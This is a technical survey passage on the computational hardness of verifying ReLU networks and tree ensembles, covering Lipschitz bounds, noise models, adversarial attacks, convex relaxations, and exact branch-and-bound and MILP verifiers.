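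In 2024 Froese and colleagues cited the result as hardness of approximation, without stating the norm or the approximation factor. Weng and colleagues describe n in their abstract as the number of neurons, but in their proof it is the number of elements to be covered. The network needs additional hidden units to compute maxima and minima, so when the factor is expressed in terms of the number of hidden units, the proof supports only a smaller constant times the logarithm.

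The weighted-cut network gives a stronger result, with only one hidden layer, if we add |x₁|/1000 to its output. The starting point is the origin, and the decision changes when the output exceeds 1. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, and raising the inputs on one side of the cut to just above 1 changes the decision. If no cut has positive weight, the original output is never positive, so |x₁| must exceed 1,000 to change the decision. In the ℓ∞ norm, r\* is therefore either at most 1 or at least 1,000, and it is NP-hard to tell which. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number gives any desired factor. The result is similar in the ℓ1 norm, where the bound of 1 rises to at most d.

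Adding one tree to an ensemble has the same effect. The tree returns a very large number when x₁ > 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The smallest change from the origin that makes the weighted-cut ensemble's output positive is then either ½ or 1,000.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is its largest rate of change, the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| divided by the distance between x and y. L gives a lower bound on r\*. For example, if a score lies 3 above the cut-off and L is 1, no change to the input smaller than 3 can alter the decision.

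For a ReLU network, L depends only on the slopes of the linear functions on its full-dimensional pieces. In the ℓ∞ norm, L is the largest sum of the absolute values of the coefficients on any one piece. Bollig's example network computes x₁ on some pieces and x₂ on the others, so L = 1. At the input (3, 2) the output is 3, and the lower bound of 3 equals the true r\*. The bound is nearly useless for Telgarsky's folding network, which stays between 0 and 1 on the unit interval but has a slope of over a billion after thirty folds.

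Computing L is also hard. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved this in 2018 for one hidden layer and Euclidean distance, and the parameterized-hardness paper of Froese and colleagues extends the result to every ℓp norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, hardness already follows from the Max-Cut network, whose Lipschitz constant is 2M, so the 0.878 threshold applies to L as well. With two hidden layers, approximating L within any factor is NP-hard, because passing the output of the weighted-cut network through another ReLU gives a function that is 0 everywhere, with L = 0, unless some cut has positive weight.

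Froese and colleagues also found an easier case, in which all the network's weights after the first layer are non-negative, making its output convex. The slope of a convex function never falls as one moves in a fixed direction, so it is largest far from the origin. This largest slope can be computed by setting all the network's constants to 0 and evaluating it at the direction. For the ℓ1 norm, only the 2d directions along the axes need checking, which takes polynomial time. For the ℓ∞ norm, the 2ᵈ corners of a cube need checking, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

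A tree ensemble has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its output never changes. In the two-tree example, the output jumps by 2 when x₂ crosses the threshold. The rate of change is 2,000 if x₂ rises by 0.001 to cross it, and two million if x₂ rises by 0.000001. A bound on r\* for an ensemble has to come from the positions of the thresholds instead.

### Noise on every weight of a network

Hard networks might be hard because of exact coincidences between their weights, which a little noise would destroy. Smoothed analysis tests this idea by letting an adversary choose an instance, adding random noise to its numbers, and measuring the expected running time. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programs is usually fast despite its slow worst cases.

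In July 2026 Soltanalian proved that noise does not make exact verification tractable in this way. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11, or about 0.0005, is added to every weight and constant of the network. Each resulting value is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to finitely many binary digits. The verifier then sees the noisy network and must answer correctly.

The proof encodes a formula of p clauses with exactly three literals each, using four hidden units per clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the literals (x or 1 − x), the clause adds

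⅔·[max(0, q₁ − ½) + max(0, q₂ − ½) + max(0, q₃ − ½)] − max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. When the inputs are 0 or 1, this equals ⅓ if one, two or three literals are true, and 0 if none is. Fractional inputs bring no advantage. Moving an input a distance δ away from 0 or 1 costs δ/3 for each literal in which it appears, and it can gain at most δ/3 for each such literal in a clause that was false. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum over the unit box is exactly a third of the largest number of clauses that can hold together. For the eight-clause formula from earlier the maximum is 7/3. The input (½, ½, ½), which defeated the first published reduction, gives −4/3.

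One false clause lowers the maximum by only ⅓, and the combined noise on a large network could easily hide that difference. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem to start from formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. For a formula with p clauses, the maximum is then either p/3 or at most 0.3p. With 6,000 clauses, it is either 2,000 or at most 1,800, so a cut-off of 1,900 leaves a margin of at least 100 on each side.

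The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to p, but with a smaller constant. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, a ReLU never enlarges a difference, and the output weights are at most 2 after clipping, so changing one weight shifts the output by at most twice the change at every input in the box. For 6,000 clauses, these bounds add up to an expected shift of at most about 54, well below the margin of 100. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−p/8).

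If an exact verifier ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, it could be used to decide which kind of formula one has. One would build the network, add the noise, and run the verifier for at most 100 times its expected running time. This would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time with a small probability of error, so NP would lie in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with error at most ⅓. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

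A similar gap theorem gives the same conclusion for the Max-Cut network. The same calculation allows noise of about 0.004 with the wider gap that follows from the unique games theorem. Experiments suggest that hard networks tolerate still more. Soltanalian combined copies of eight-clause networks, giving each copy separate inputs and adding the outputs. At a noise level of 0.042, a single copy kept its correct answer in 69.5 per cent of simulated cases, and 128 copies together did so in 99.1 per cent. At 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum consistently in one direction, and adding copies no longer brought the rate close to 100 per cent.

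The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, including ones an adversary builds from formulas. It gives no information about running times on typical trained networks. Only the weights are noisy, while the box and the cut-off stay exact.

### Noise on the thresholds of trees

Noise on leaf values causes no new difficulty for this kind of proof, because an input reaches one leaf per tree and the output shifts by the sum of those leaves' noise. But even a tiny shift in a threshold can send an input to a different leaf and change the output by the full difference between the two leaf values. Thresholds therefore have no counterpart to the bound on the effect of each weight in a network.

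Adding random noise to the thresholds can raise the triangle ensemble's maximum output from 2 to 3. Its trees all compare inputs with the same number, ½. If each comparison receives its own noise, the thresholds divide the space into 60 grid cells instead of 8. Suppose the tree for edge {1, 2} compares x₁ with 0.4998 and the tree for edge {1, 3} compares it with 0.5001. At x₁ = ½, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, node 1 counts as "above" in the first tree and "below" in the second, so both edges cross. Edge {2, 3} crosses too, so the output is 3, although no cut of a triangle has more than two crossing edges. Any noise that separates the two thresholds for x₁ has this effect, however small.

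Adding two trees for each edge, one for each end, avoids the problem. Each tree returns −1 if the input at its end lies between ¼ and ¾, and 0 otherwise. An input among the separated thresholds near ½ can gain at most 1 for each edge at its node, but it now loses 1 for each of those edges, so moving it to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. In the triangle, the false value of 3 drops to 1, while the true maximum stays at 2. Noise of size 2^−11 almost never moves a threshold by as much as ⅛, and a threshold that does move that far affects only one tree.

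The rest of the proof then applies to ensembles too. The gap in Max-Cut grows with the number of edges, the ensemble has three small trees per edge, and the total leaf noise is less than the gap. So unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier for ensembles runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every ensemble either.

### Weights known only within a range

In Soltanalian's model, the verifier is given the noisy weights. The problem is harder if each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, as with analog chips or memory faults. The verifier must then decide whether some combination of weights and input violates the condition.

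In September, Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and many researchers expect it to be harder. In October, OpenAI released an upper bound for a more general problem, which Fortnow (2026) lists in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". The counting hierarchy is a family of complexity classes built on counting solutions.

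The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown weights by unknown values from the previous layer, which makes the constraints nonlinear. The ReLUs are not the cause, because Wurm's result holds even if every unit passes z on unchanged. With known weights, a query on such a network is a linear program. The result also holds if the intervals shrink as the network grows, in inverse proportion to any fixed power of its size.

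For example, a network can feed the number 1 into two units through unknown weights a and b, so that the units output a and b. It can then use b again as the weight on a connection from the first unit, which gives a·b. If a violation requires a = 2b and a·b = 1, the only positive solution is a = √2 and b = 1/√2. Both numbers are irrational, so nobody can write the faulty weights with finitely many digits as a certificate. Wurm concludes that no MILP of polynomial size can express the general problem unless the existential theory of the reals lies in NP. The construction needs a network that uses the same weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. The complexity is open if every weight has its own interval and appears only once.

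For tree ensembles, the query remains in NP when parameters are uncertain. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess one leaf from each tree and treat the inputs, thresholds and leaf values as unknowns. Each comparison on the path to a chosen leaf has the form x ≤ η or x > η, which is linear even if η is unknown. The output is a sum of unknown leaf values, so it is linear too. A linear program can therefore check the guess in polynomial time, even if several trees share a threshold.

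## Bounds from attacks and relaxations

No fast method can approximate r\* well for every model, but upper and lower bounds can often locate it well enough. An attack searches for an input near x on which the model decides differently. If it finds one at distance r, then r\* is at most r. A relaxation covers every output that the model can produce for inputs within some radius of x, and possibly other outputs. If none of these changes the decision, the model is safe within that radius, so r\* is at least that large.

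For example, if we start at the centre of the unit box in the Max-Cut network for the triangle graph, and the decision changes when the output exceeds 1, then r\* is ¼, as shown earlier. A relaxation described below proves that the output within distance r of the centre is at most 6r, so the network is safe up to r = 1/6. An attack that lowers x₁ by r and raises x₃ by r reaches an output of 4r, which exceeds 1 once r exceeds ¼. Together, the relaxation and the attack show that r\* lies between 1/6 and ¼. The upper bound is exact, but proving that would take a better relaxation.

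### Attacks with and without gradients

An attack on a network can follow the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the allowed radius, moves every input a little in the direction that favours a different decision, moves any input that has left the allowed range back to the edge of that range, and repeats. Each step takes about as much computation as running the network forwards and backwards once. The attack can miss a violation because the gradient describes only the linear piece containing the current point. At the centre in the example above, every unit is inactive and the gradient is 0, so the attack has to start elsewhere.

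The gradient of an ensemble is 0 inside every box and undefined on the thresholds, so it can't guide an attack. Some attacks use only the model's decisions and search along the boundary between them. An ensemble's boundary is made of flat steps, and getting round a corner may require moving away from x first, so these attacks often get stuck.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over leaf tuples instead of points. Their attack starts from any input with a different decision from x and repeats four steps:

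1. Find the point nearest to x in the box of the current leaf tuple.
2. List the trees whose chosen leaf has an edge of its box at this point. Changing a single leaf can bring the point closer to x only if it belongs to one of these trees.
3. For each listed tree, intersect the boxes of the other K − 1 chosen leaves and find the tree's other leaves that overlap this intersection. Each gives a valid leaf tuple that differs from the current one in one tree.
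4. Among the new tuples that still have the changed decision, move to the one nearest to x. Stop if none is nearer than the current tuple.

Suppose the two-tree ensemble accepts inputs with a score above 1.5, and x is (2.5, 2), where the score is 4. The attack might start in the box with output −1, whose nearest point to x is (2, 1), at distance 1. Changing the second tree's leaf moves the attack to the box above, where the output is 1. The ensemble still rejects inputs there, and the nearest point to x is now (2, 2), at distance ½. The only closer box contains x, so the attack stops with the exact value of r\*, ½.

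Changing one tree at a time fails when several trees share a threshold. In the triangle ensemble, moving x₁ across ½ changes the leaves of two trees at once, so no two valid leaf tuples differ in a single tree. The program therefore also allows moves that cross one threshold and change all the affected trees together. It can still stop too early, so it uses 20 random starting points and tries small random moves when it gets stuck.

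The table gives average ℓ∞ distances for boosted trees, with all inputs scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, covtype contains forest cover data, and HIGGS contains particle-physics data. The exact values come from a MILP.

| Dataset | Exact r\* | Attack | Exact time | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 375 s | 0.237 s |
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
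| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

The exact averages cover only 50 examples each, while the attack's averages cover 500. On MNIST the attack's perturbations are about twice as large as necessary, but the best of the other attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested needed perturbations of 0.056 and took 4.42 seconds. On an MNIST model trained to resist attacks, the attack's average perturbation was 0.290, compared with an exact average of 0.270.

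### The triangle relaxation of a ReLU

Suppose we know that a hidden unit's weighted sum z stays between L and U on S. If L ≥ 0, the unit always outputs z, and if U ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Such a unit is stable, and an LP can represent it exactly. A unit with L < 0 < U is unstable. If we plot its output h against z, we get a bent line from (L, 0) through (0, 0) to (U, U). The smallest convex set containing this line is the triangle with those three corners:

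h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L).

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation turns the verification query into an LP. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows outputs up to U·|L|/(U + |L|). With L = −1 and U = 1, this maximum is ½.

In the Max-Cut network for the triangle graph, each edge has two units, whose weighted sums xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ both range from −1 to 1 on the unit box. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it allows all six units to output 1 and gives a bound of 6. The triangle relaxation allows an edge's two units to output at most (z + 1)/2 and (−z + 1)/2, where z = xᵢ − xⱼ. These limits add up to 1, so the bound for three edges is 3, while the true maximum is 2. The relaxation reaches 3 at (½, ½, ½), where it allows every unit to output ½ although the actual outputs are all 0. Within distance r of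 the centre, L and U are −2r and 2r, and the same calculation gives the bound of 6r used above.

L and U are easy to find in the first hidden layer, where z depends only on the inputs. For later layers, a verifier computes them from the relaxation of the earlier layers. Finding the tightest bounds this way takes two LPs per hidden unit. A loose bound in one layer makes the triangles in the next layer larger.

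### Linear bound propagation

Most fast verifiers avoid LPs by keeping only one line below each unstable unit and one above it:

αz ≤ h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show how to turn these lines into a bound on the whole network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values h.
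2. For an upper bound, replace each h that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each h that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the values of the layer before.
3. Repeat this for each earlier layer. This ends with an inequality f(x) ≤ a·x + c that holds for every x in S.
4. Maximise the right-hand side. If each input can move by up to ε from a point x₀, the maximum is a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

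Computing L and U requires one such backward pass for each hidden layer, so the number of layer-by-layer substitutions grows with the square of the depth.

The choice of α can matter a great deal. One fold of Telgarsky's network is T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½). For x between 0 and 1, its first unit is stable and its second has L = −½ and U = ½. The second unit has a negative weight, so the upper bound uses its lower line:

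T(x) ≤ 2x − 4α(x − ½).

Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a bound of 2. With α = ½ the terms in x cancel, and the bound is 1, the true maximum. The upper line gives T(x) ≥ 0, which is also exact. The input to the next fold therefore lies between 0 and 1 again, and the same calculation applies. After thirty folds the network has more than a billion pieces, but the bound is still 1. With interval arithmetic, the upper bound doubles at every fold and ends above a billion.

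DeepPoly and CROWN set α to 0 or 1 for each unit, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Fast-Lin (Weng et al.) gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is ½ here. This slope is best for the folding network, but DeepPoly and CROWN usually do better on trained networks.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many such methods. Some simplified the LP, as above, while others worked with its dual, searching for good multipliers for the constraints. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of z alone can give a better bound than the LP with the full triangle for every unit. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

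To measure how much looser the faster methods' bounds were, they solved the full LP, including the LPs for L and U, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. For MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, the table shows what share of test images a network gets wrong when an adversary may change every pixel by up to the given radius.

| Training | Radius | PGD attack: at least | MILP | Full triangle LP: at most | Fast bound: at most |
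|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To improve the relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Where the MILP ran out of time on some images, its result is a range. For the first two networks, the full LP improves on the fast bound by about ten percentage points but stays far above the highest value consistent with the MILP result. A better algorithm for solving the same relaxation could not have closed that gap.

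The relaxation is much tighter for the third network, because that network was trained to make the bound tight. At a radius of 0.3, a network trained this way has an exact error of 59.9 per cent. The LP gives an upper bound of 60.2 per cent and the attack a lower bound of 57.3 per cent, so the relaxation is closer to the exact error. However, this training greatly reduces accuracy, and the network misclassifies 39 per cent of the images even without an adversary.

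### Relaxing a unit together with its inputs

About a year after the barrier was reported, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method can overcome it while still treating one unit at a time, by relaxing h as a function of all the unit's inputs instead of their weighted sum z.

Bollig's example network shows the difference. On the unit square it computes x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the larger of the two inputs, so its maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation gives

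f(x) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 at the corner (1, 1). At this corner z = 0, and the triangle allows h = ½ as a mixture of the cases z = −1 and z = 1. But those cases occur only at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0), and mixing these in equal parts gives (½, ½), not (1, 1). The triangle can't exclude the mixture at (1, 1), because it keeps only z and forgets which inputs produced it. The convex hull in the variables x₁, x₂ and h adds the inequalities h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ 1 − x₂. The last one gives f(x) ≤ x₂ + 1 − x₂ = 1, the exact answer.

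A unit with many inputs can need exponentially many such inequalities. But given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time linear in the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add inequalities only when needed. They tested a fast version based on bound propagation and a slower one that solves LPs. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 MNIST test images each method verified on two networks.

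| Method | 6 layers of 100 units | Time per image | 9 layers of 200 units | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 s | 259 | 5.6 s |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 50.5 s | 307 | 2,825 s |
| New inequalities, fast | 279 | 8.7 s | 392 | 57 s |
| New inequalities, LP | 429 | 137 s | 528 | 3,451 s |
| Not broken by a gradient attack | 842 | | 911 | |

The fast version verified more images than the full triangle LP in much less time. Even so, on the smaller network, the best of these methods could not verify 413 images that the attack also failed to break.

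### Relaxing several units together

The new inequalities do not improve the bound for the triangle graph. At the centre of the unit box, they still allow each of the six units to output ½, for a total of 3. Relaxing the two units of each edge together does not improve it either, because each edge on its own can contribute 1. The bound falls to 2 only when a relaxation covers all three edges together and so rules out all three crossing the same cut.

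Multi-neuron methods relax groups of units in this way. One of them, kPoly, verified 441 images on the smaller network in the table and 506 on the larger one, about as many as the LP version of the new inequalities. If a network has one hidden layer, the convex hull of all its units together always gives the exact maximum, because every point of the hull is a mixture of true outputs. Finding the best bound over this hull is therefore NP-hard, since an exact maximum would solve Max-Cut.

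With more layers, even this computationally demanding relaxation can give loose bounds, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. They assume that the verifier can compute the exact convex hull of each layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce. But the convex hull of these pairs also contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the output would be 0. The verifier bounds the later layers using only this hull, so it can't rule out 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

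Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent, relaxing that share at a time fails on some network. They construct the network by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no group of layers relaxed together is long enough to connect the two parts of the example. They call the result a universal convex barrier and have checked the proofs in Lean. The barrier holds however long the verifier takes to compute each hull, whereas the hardness results of Froese and colleagues limit what an algorithm can compute in polynomial time.

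Multi-neuron relaxations do allow exact bounds for more functions than the triangle relaxation. In 2024 Maximilian Baader and colleagues showed that no ReLU network computing the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on the unit square. Mao and colleagues prove that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network for which the layer-by-layer hull gives exact bounds. Their construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, so it requires knowing the answer already and isn't a verification method. It does suggest that training could produce networks that suit these relaxations.

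### Bounds for tree ensembles

The simplest bound for an ensemble adds up the largest leaf value that each tree can reach within S, whether or not those leaves overlap. For the triangle graph, this leaf-sum bound is 3, the same as the triangle relaxation gives for the network.

Chen and colleagues improve it in two ways. The path bound puts the trees in some order and requires each chosen leaf to overlap the one chosen in the tree before. If dᵢ is the largest total of any such path that ends at leaf i, and vᵢ is the value of that leaf, then

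dᵢ = vᵢ + max dⱼ,

where j runs over the leaves of the previous tree that overlap leaf i. Working through the trees in order gives every dᵢ, and the largest value in the last tree is the bound.

In the three-tree example from the section on piece-by-piece search, the path bound is 7, the true maximum, and the leaf-sum bound is 10. For the triangle graph, the path bound is still 3. A path can have x₁ low and x₂ high in the first tree, x₁ low and x₃ high in the second, and x₃ high and x₂ low in the third, where "low" means at most ½. Neighbouring trees are compatible along this path, but the first and third require different values of x₂, and the path bound does not account for conflicts between trees that are not neighbours.

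The other improvement is to merge trees as in the clique search, but only within small groups. Merging the first two trees for the triangle graph gives eight boxes, and each box fixes which side of ½ each input is on. In a box where both trees return 1, x₂ and x₃ are on the same side, so the third tree returns 0. The path bound over the merged tree and the third tree is therefore 2, the true maximum. The leaf-sum bound is still 2 + 1 = 3 after this merge, and reaches 2 only when all three trees are merged.

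Chen and colleagues compared their merged bound, mostly combined with leaf sums, with an exact MILP and its LP relaxation. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii. The second column is for an older attack that uses only the model's decisions.

| Dataset | Attack (upper bound) | Exact r\* | Merged bound | LP bound | Exact time | Merged time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
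| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| covtype | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

The HIGGS model has 300 trees and 28 inputs. Merging its trees once, in groups of four, gave 79 per cent of the exact radius about 3,000 times faster than the MILP. Adding the path bound raised the average only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and took 22.1 seconds. For HIGGS, MNIST and covtype, the exact and LP averages again cover 50 examples, while the other averages cover 500. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues report an exact average of 0.004 for HIGGS, although they used the same models. Both experiments show that fast methods can get close to r\* from either side on this dataset.

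The LP bound was poor on every model in the table, and on HIGGS it took 50 minutes, nearly as long as the MILP. In the LP, the MILP's 0/1 variables for the comparisons can be fractions. For the triangle graph, every comparison can be ½ and each tree can take half of each of two opposite leaves with value 1, so the total is again 3. The same kind of mixture makes the triangle relaxation fail at the centre of the box. In a real ensemble, an input can also "half cross" a threshold, so a tiny perturbation can appear to change the decision.

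### Choosing which trees to combine

Merging treats all leaves alike, including those that have no effect on the bound. If it combines trees in pairs, each round can square the number of boxes in a group, so the method often runs out of time or memory after a few rounds. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) replaces merging with a best-first search called Veritas, which builds leaf tuples one tree at a time. It scores each partial tuple by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the largest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. Veritas keeps a list of partial tuples and repeatedly extends the one with the highest score, which is always an upper bound on the ensemble's maximum.

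For the triangle graph, the search starts with the leaf-sum bound of 3. Choosing a leaf with value 1 in the first tree leaves the score at 3, since each of the other trees can still reach 1 on its own. Choosing a leaf in the second tree as well fixes all three inputs, and the score is then at most 2. The first tree has only two leaves with value 1, so the bound falls to 2 after the search has extended both.

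To find good inputs early, Veritas can also give less weight to trees it has not reached yet, which favours nearly complete tuples. A complete tuple gives an actual input, whose output is a lower bound on the maximum. The search therefore produces both upper and lower bounds and can stop at any time.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on 1,260 robustness problems for an MNIST model with 50 trees, allowing ten seconds for each bound. Veritas gave a better bound on the output every time, but this led to a larger verified radius in only 15.5 per cent of the problems. It also proved that its radius was the best possible in 99 per cent of the problems. Its advantage was greater when the allowed inputs covered more of the space. On 2,160 random maximisation problems for each of four datasets, Veritas's upper and lower bounds differed by at most half the upper bound in more than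 95 per cent of cases for three datasets and 69 per cent for a version of HIGGS. Merging produced bounds this close in only 3 to 11 per cent of cases for the first three datasets.

### What happens on a smaller set

Relaxations of both models tighten as S shrinks, but in different ways. The largest error of a ReLU's triangle relaxation is at most a quarter of the range U − L. In the first hidden layer, halving the width of the box halves that range and therefore the error bound. A unit adds no error once the box lies entirely on one side of its boundary.

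The leaf-sum bound depends only on which leaves the box can reach, so shrinking the box has no effect until some leaf becomes unreachable. The bound can then fall by the full difference between two leaf values. Around the centre of the triangle example, the network's bound is 6r for a box of radius r. The ensemble's bound stays at 3 however small r is, because the box always contains points on both sides of ½. Splitting the box at ½ in all three inputs makes the leaf-sum bound exact on each piece, because every tree then has only one reachable leaf.

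## Exact verifiers and how far they scale

Relaxations tighten as the set of inputs shrinks, and complete verifiers use this to reach exact answers. They first bound the output over the input set S. If the bound doesn't settle the query, they split the problem into cases, bound each case, drop those the bounds settle and split the rest. This procedure, called branch and bound, returns "safe" when no cases are left, or "unsafe" when it finds an input that violates the condition. In the worst case, the number of cases is exponential in the size of the model. In practice, it depends on how tight the bounds are and which splits the verifier chooses.

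### Six cases for the triangle

Both Max-Cut models of the triangle graph have a maximum of 2 on the unit box, but the triangle relaxation of the network and the leaf-sum bound of the ensemble give 3. Branch and bound can close this gap.

Soltanalian's network has two hidden units per edge, with weighted sums xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ. If the first unit for edge {1, 2} is active, then x₁ ≥ x₂, so the edge's other unit outputs 0 and the edge contributes exactly x₁ − x₂. If the first unit is inactive, the edge contributes x₂ − x₁. The relaxation still allows the other two edges 1 each, so the bound stays at 3 in both cases. A second split, on edge {1, 3}, gives four cases:

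| Case | Exact part of the output | Bound including edge {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₃ | x₃ − x₂ | 2 |
| x₃ ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ − x₃ | 2 |
| x₁ is the largest | 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | 3 |
| x₁ is the smallest | x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁ | 3 |

The first two cases are finished. Splitting the other two on edge {2, 3} removes the last relaxed units. The output is then twice the difference between the largest and smallest inputs, so it is at most 2. The search ends with six cases, one for each ordering of the inputs.

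For the ensemble, the search can split an input at the threshold ½, into low (at most ½) and high. Splitting on x₁ leaves the bound at 3 in both halves, because each tree can still return 1. Splitting on x₂ as well gives four cases. If x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high, the tree for edge {1, 2} returns 0 and the bound is 2. In the other two cases, that tree returns 1 and the bound is still 3, so the search also splits on x₃. Exactly one of the remaining trees then returns 1, for a total of 2. The search again ends with six cases.

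Branching on leaves gives the same count. The first tree has two leaves with value 0, and the bound is already 2 for each. It also has two leaves with value 1, each compatible with two leaves of the second tree. This makes four more cases, and the earlier search showed that the total is at most 2 in each.

Both models need six cases, but this is a coincidence. The network's cases are its six full-dimensional pieces. The ensemble has eight boxes, and the search settles four of them individually and the other four in two pairs, because it never has to split on x₃ when x₁ and x₂ are on the same side.

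A search that only splits the network's inputs into smaller boxes, without deciding whether any unit is active, would never finish in this example. In a box where x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to w and x₃ from 1 − w to 1, the relaxation lets edge {1, 2} contribute w. The other edges can together contribute 2, so the bound is 2 + w, which stays above 2 however small w is. The search would succeed if the condition were f(x) ≤ 2.1, because halving every input's range four times reduces w to 1/16. An ensemble search that splits inputs at thresholds always ends, because there are finitely many thresholds. A network search that splits on units also always ends, after at most 2ᵘ cases for u units.

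Splitting inputs can still be better when a network has few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and hidden units on larger ReLU networks, as its developers describe in Ladner and colleagues.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and delays splitting units into active and inactive cases. It treats each unit's weighted sum z and output h as separate variables and first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints. These values usually violate h = max(0, z) for some units. Reluplex repairs such a unit by changing h to fit z or z to fit h, then adjusts other variables so that the linear constraints hold again. It splits a unit only after repeated repairs have failed.

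The test case was ACAS Xu, the airborne collision-avoidance system. It has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and gives a score to each of five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property, for example, limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

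Ladner and colleagues write that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some queries did not finish. The annual competition for network verifiers now uses 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026 three tools solved all of them, finding 139 safe and 47 unsafe. The fastest took one to three seconds per query on the first few dozen, not counting start-up. Part of this speed-up comes from better hardware, since the three tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

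### The mixed-integer encoding

A network query can also go to a general-purpose MILP solver. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake developed this approach for networks in work published in 2019. If a unit's weighted sum z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with these constraints:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z;
- h ≤ U·a;
- h ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z with z ≥ 0 if a = 1, and h = 0 with z ≤ 0 if a = 0. U and L are "big-M" constants, large enough that each of the last two constraints has no effect when it shouldn't apply. Stable units don't need the variable a.

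A MILP solver runs branch and bound on the variables a. At each step, it lets the undecided ones take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting LP. Eliminating a from the constraints gives

h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the same bound as the triangle LP and improves it by splitting.

The constants L and U matter because loose values give the solver a much worse starting bound. In the triangle graph's network, z ranges from −1 to 1, and the first bound is 3. With L = −10 and U = 10, the encoding would still be correct, but each edge could contribute 10 to the relaxation, raising the first bound to 30. Implementations therefore spend time computing tight values of L and U before the search begins.

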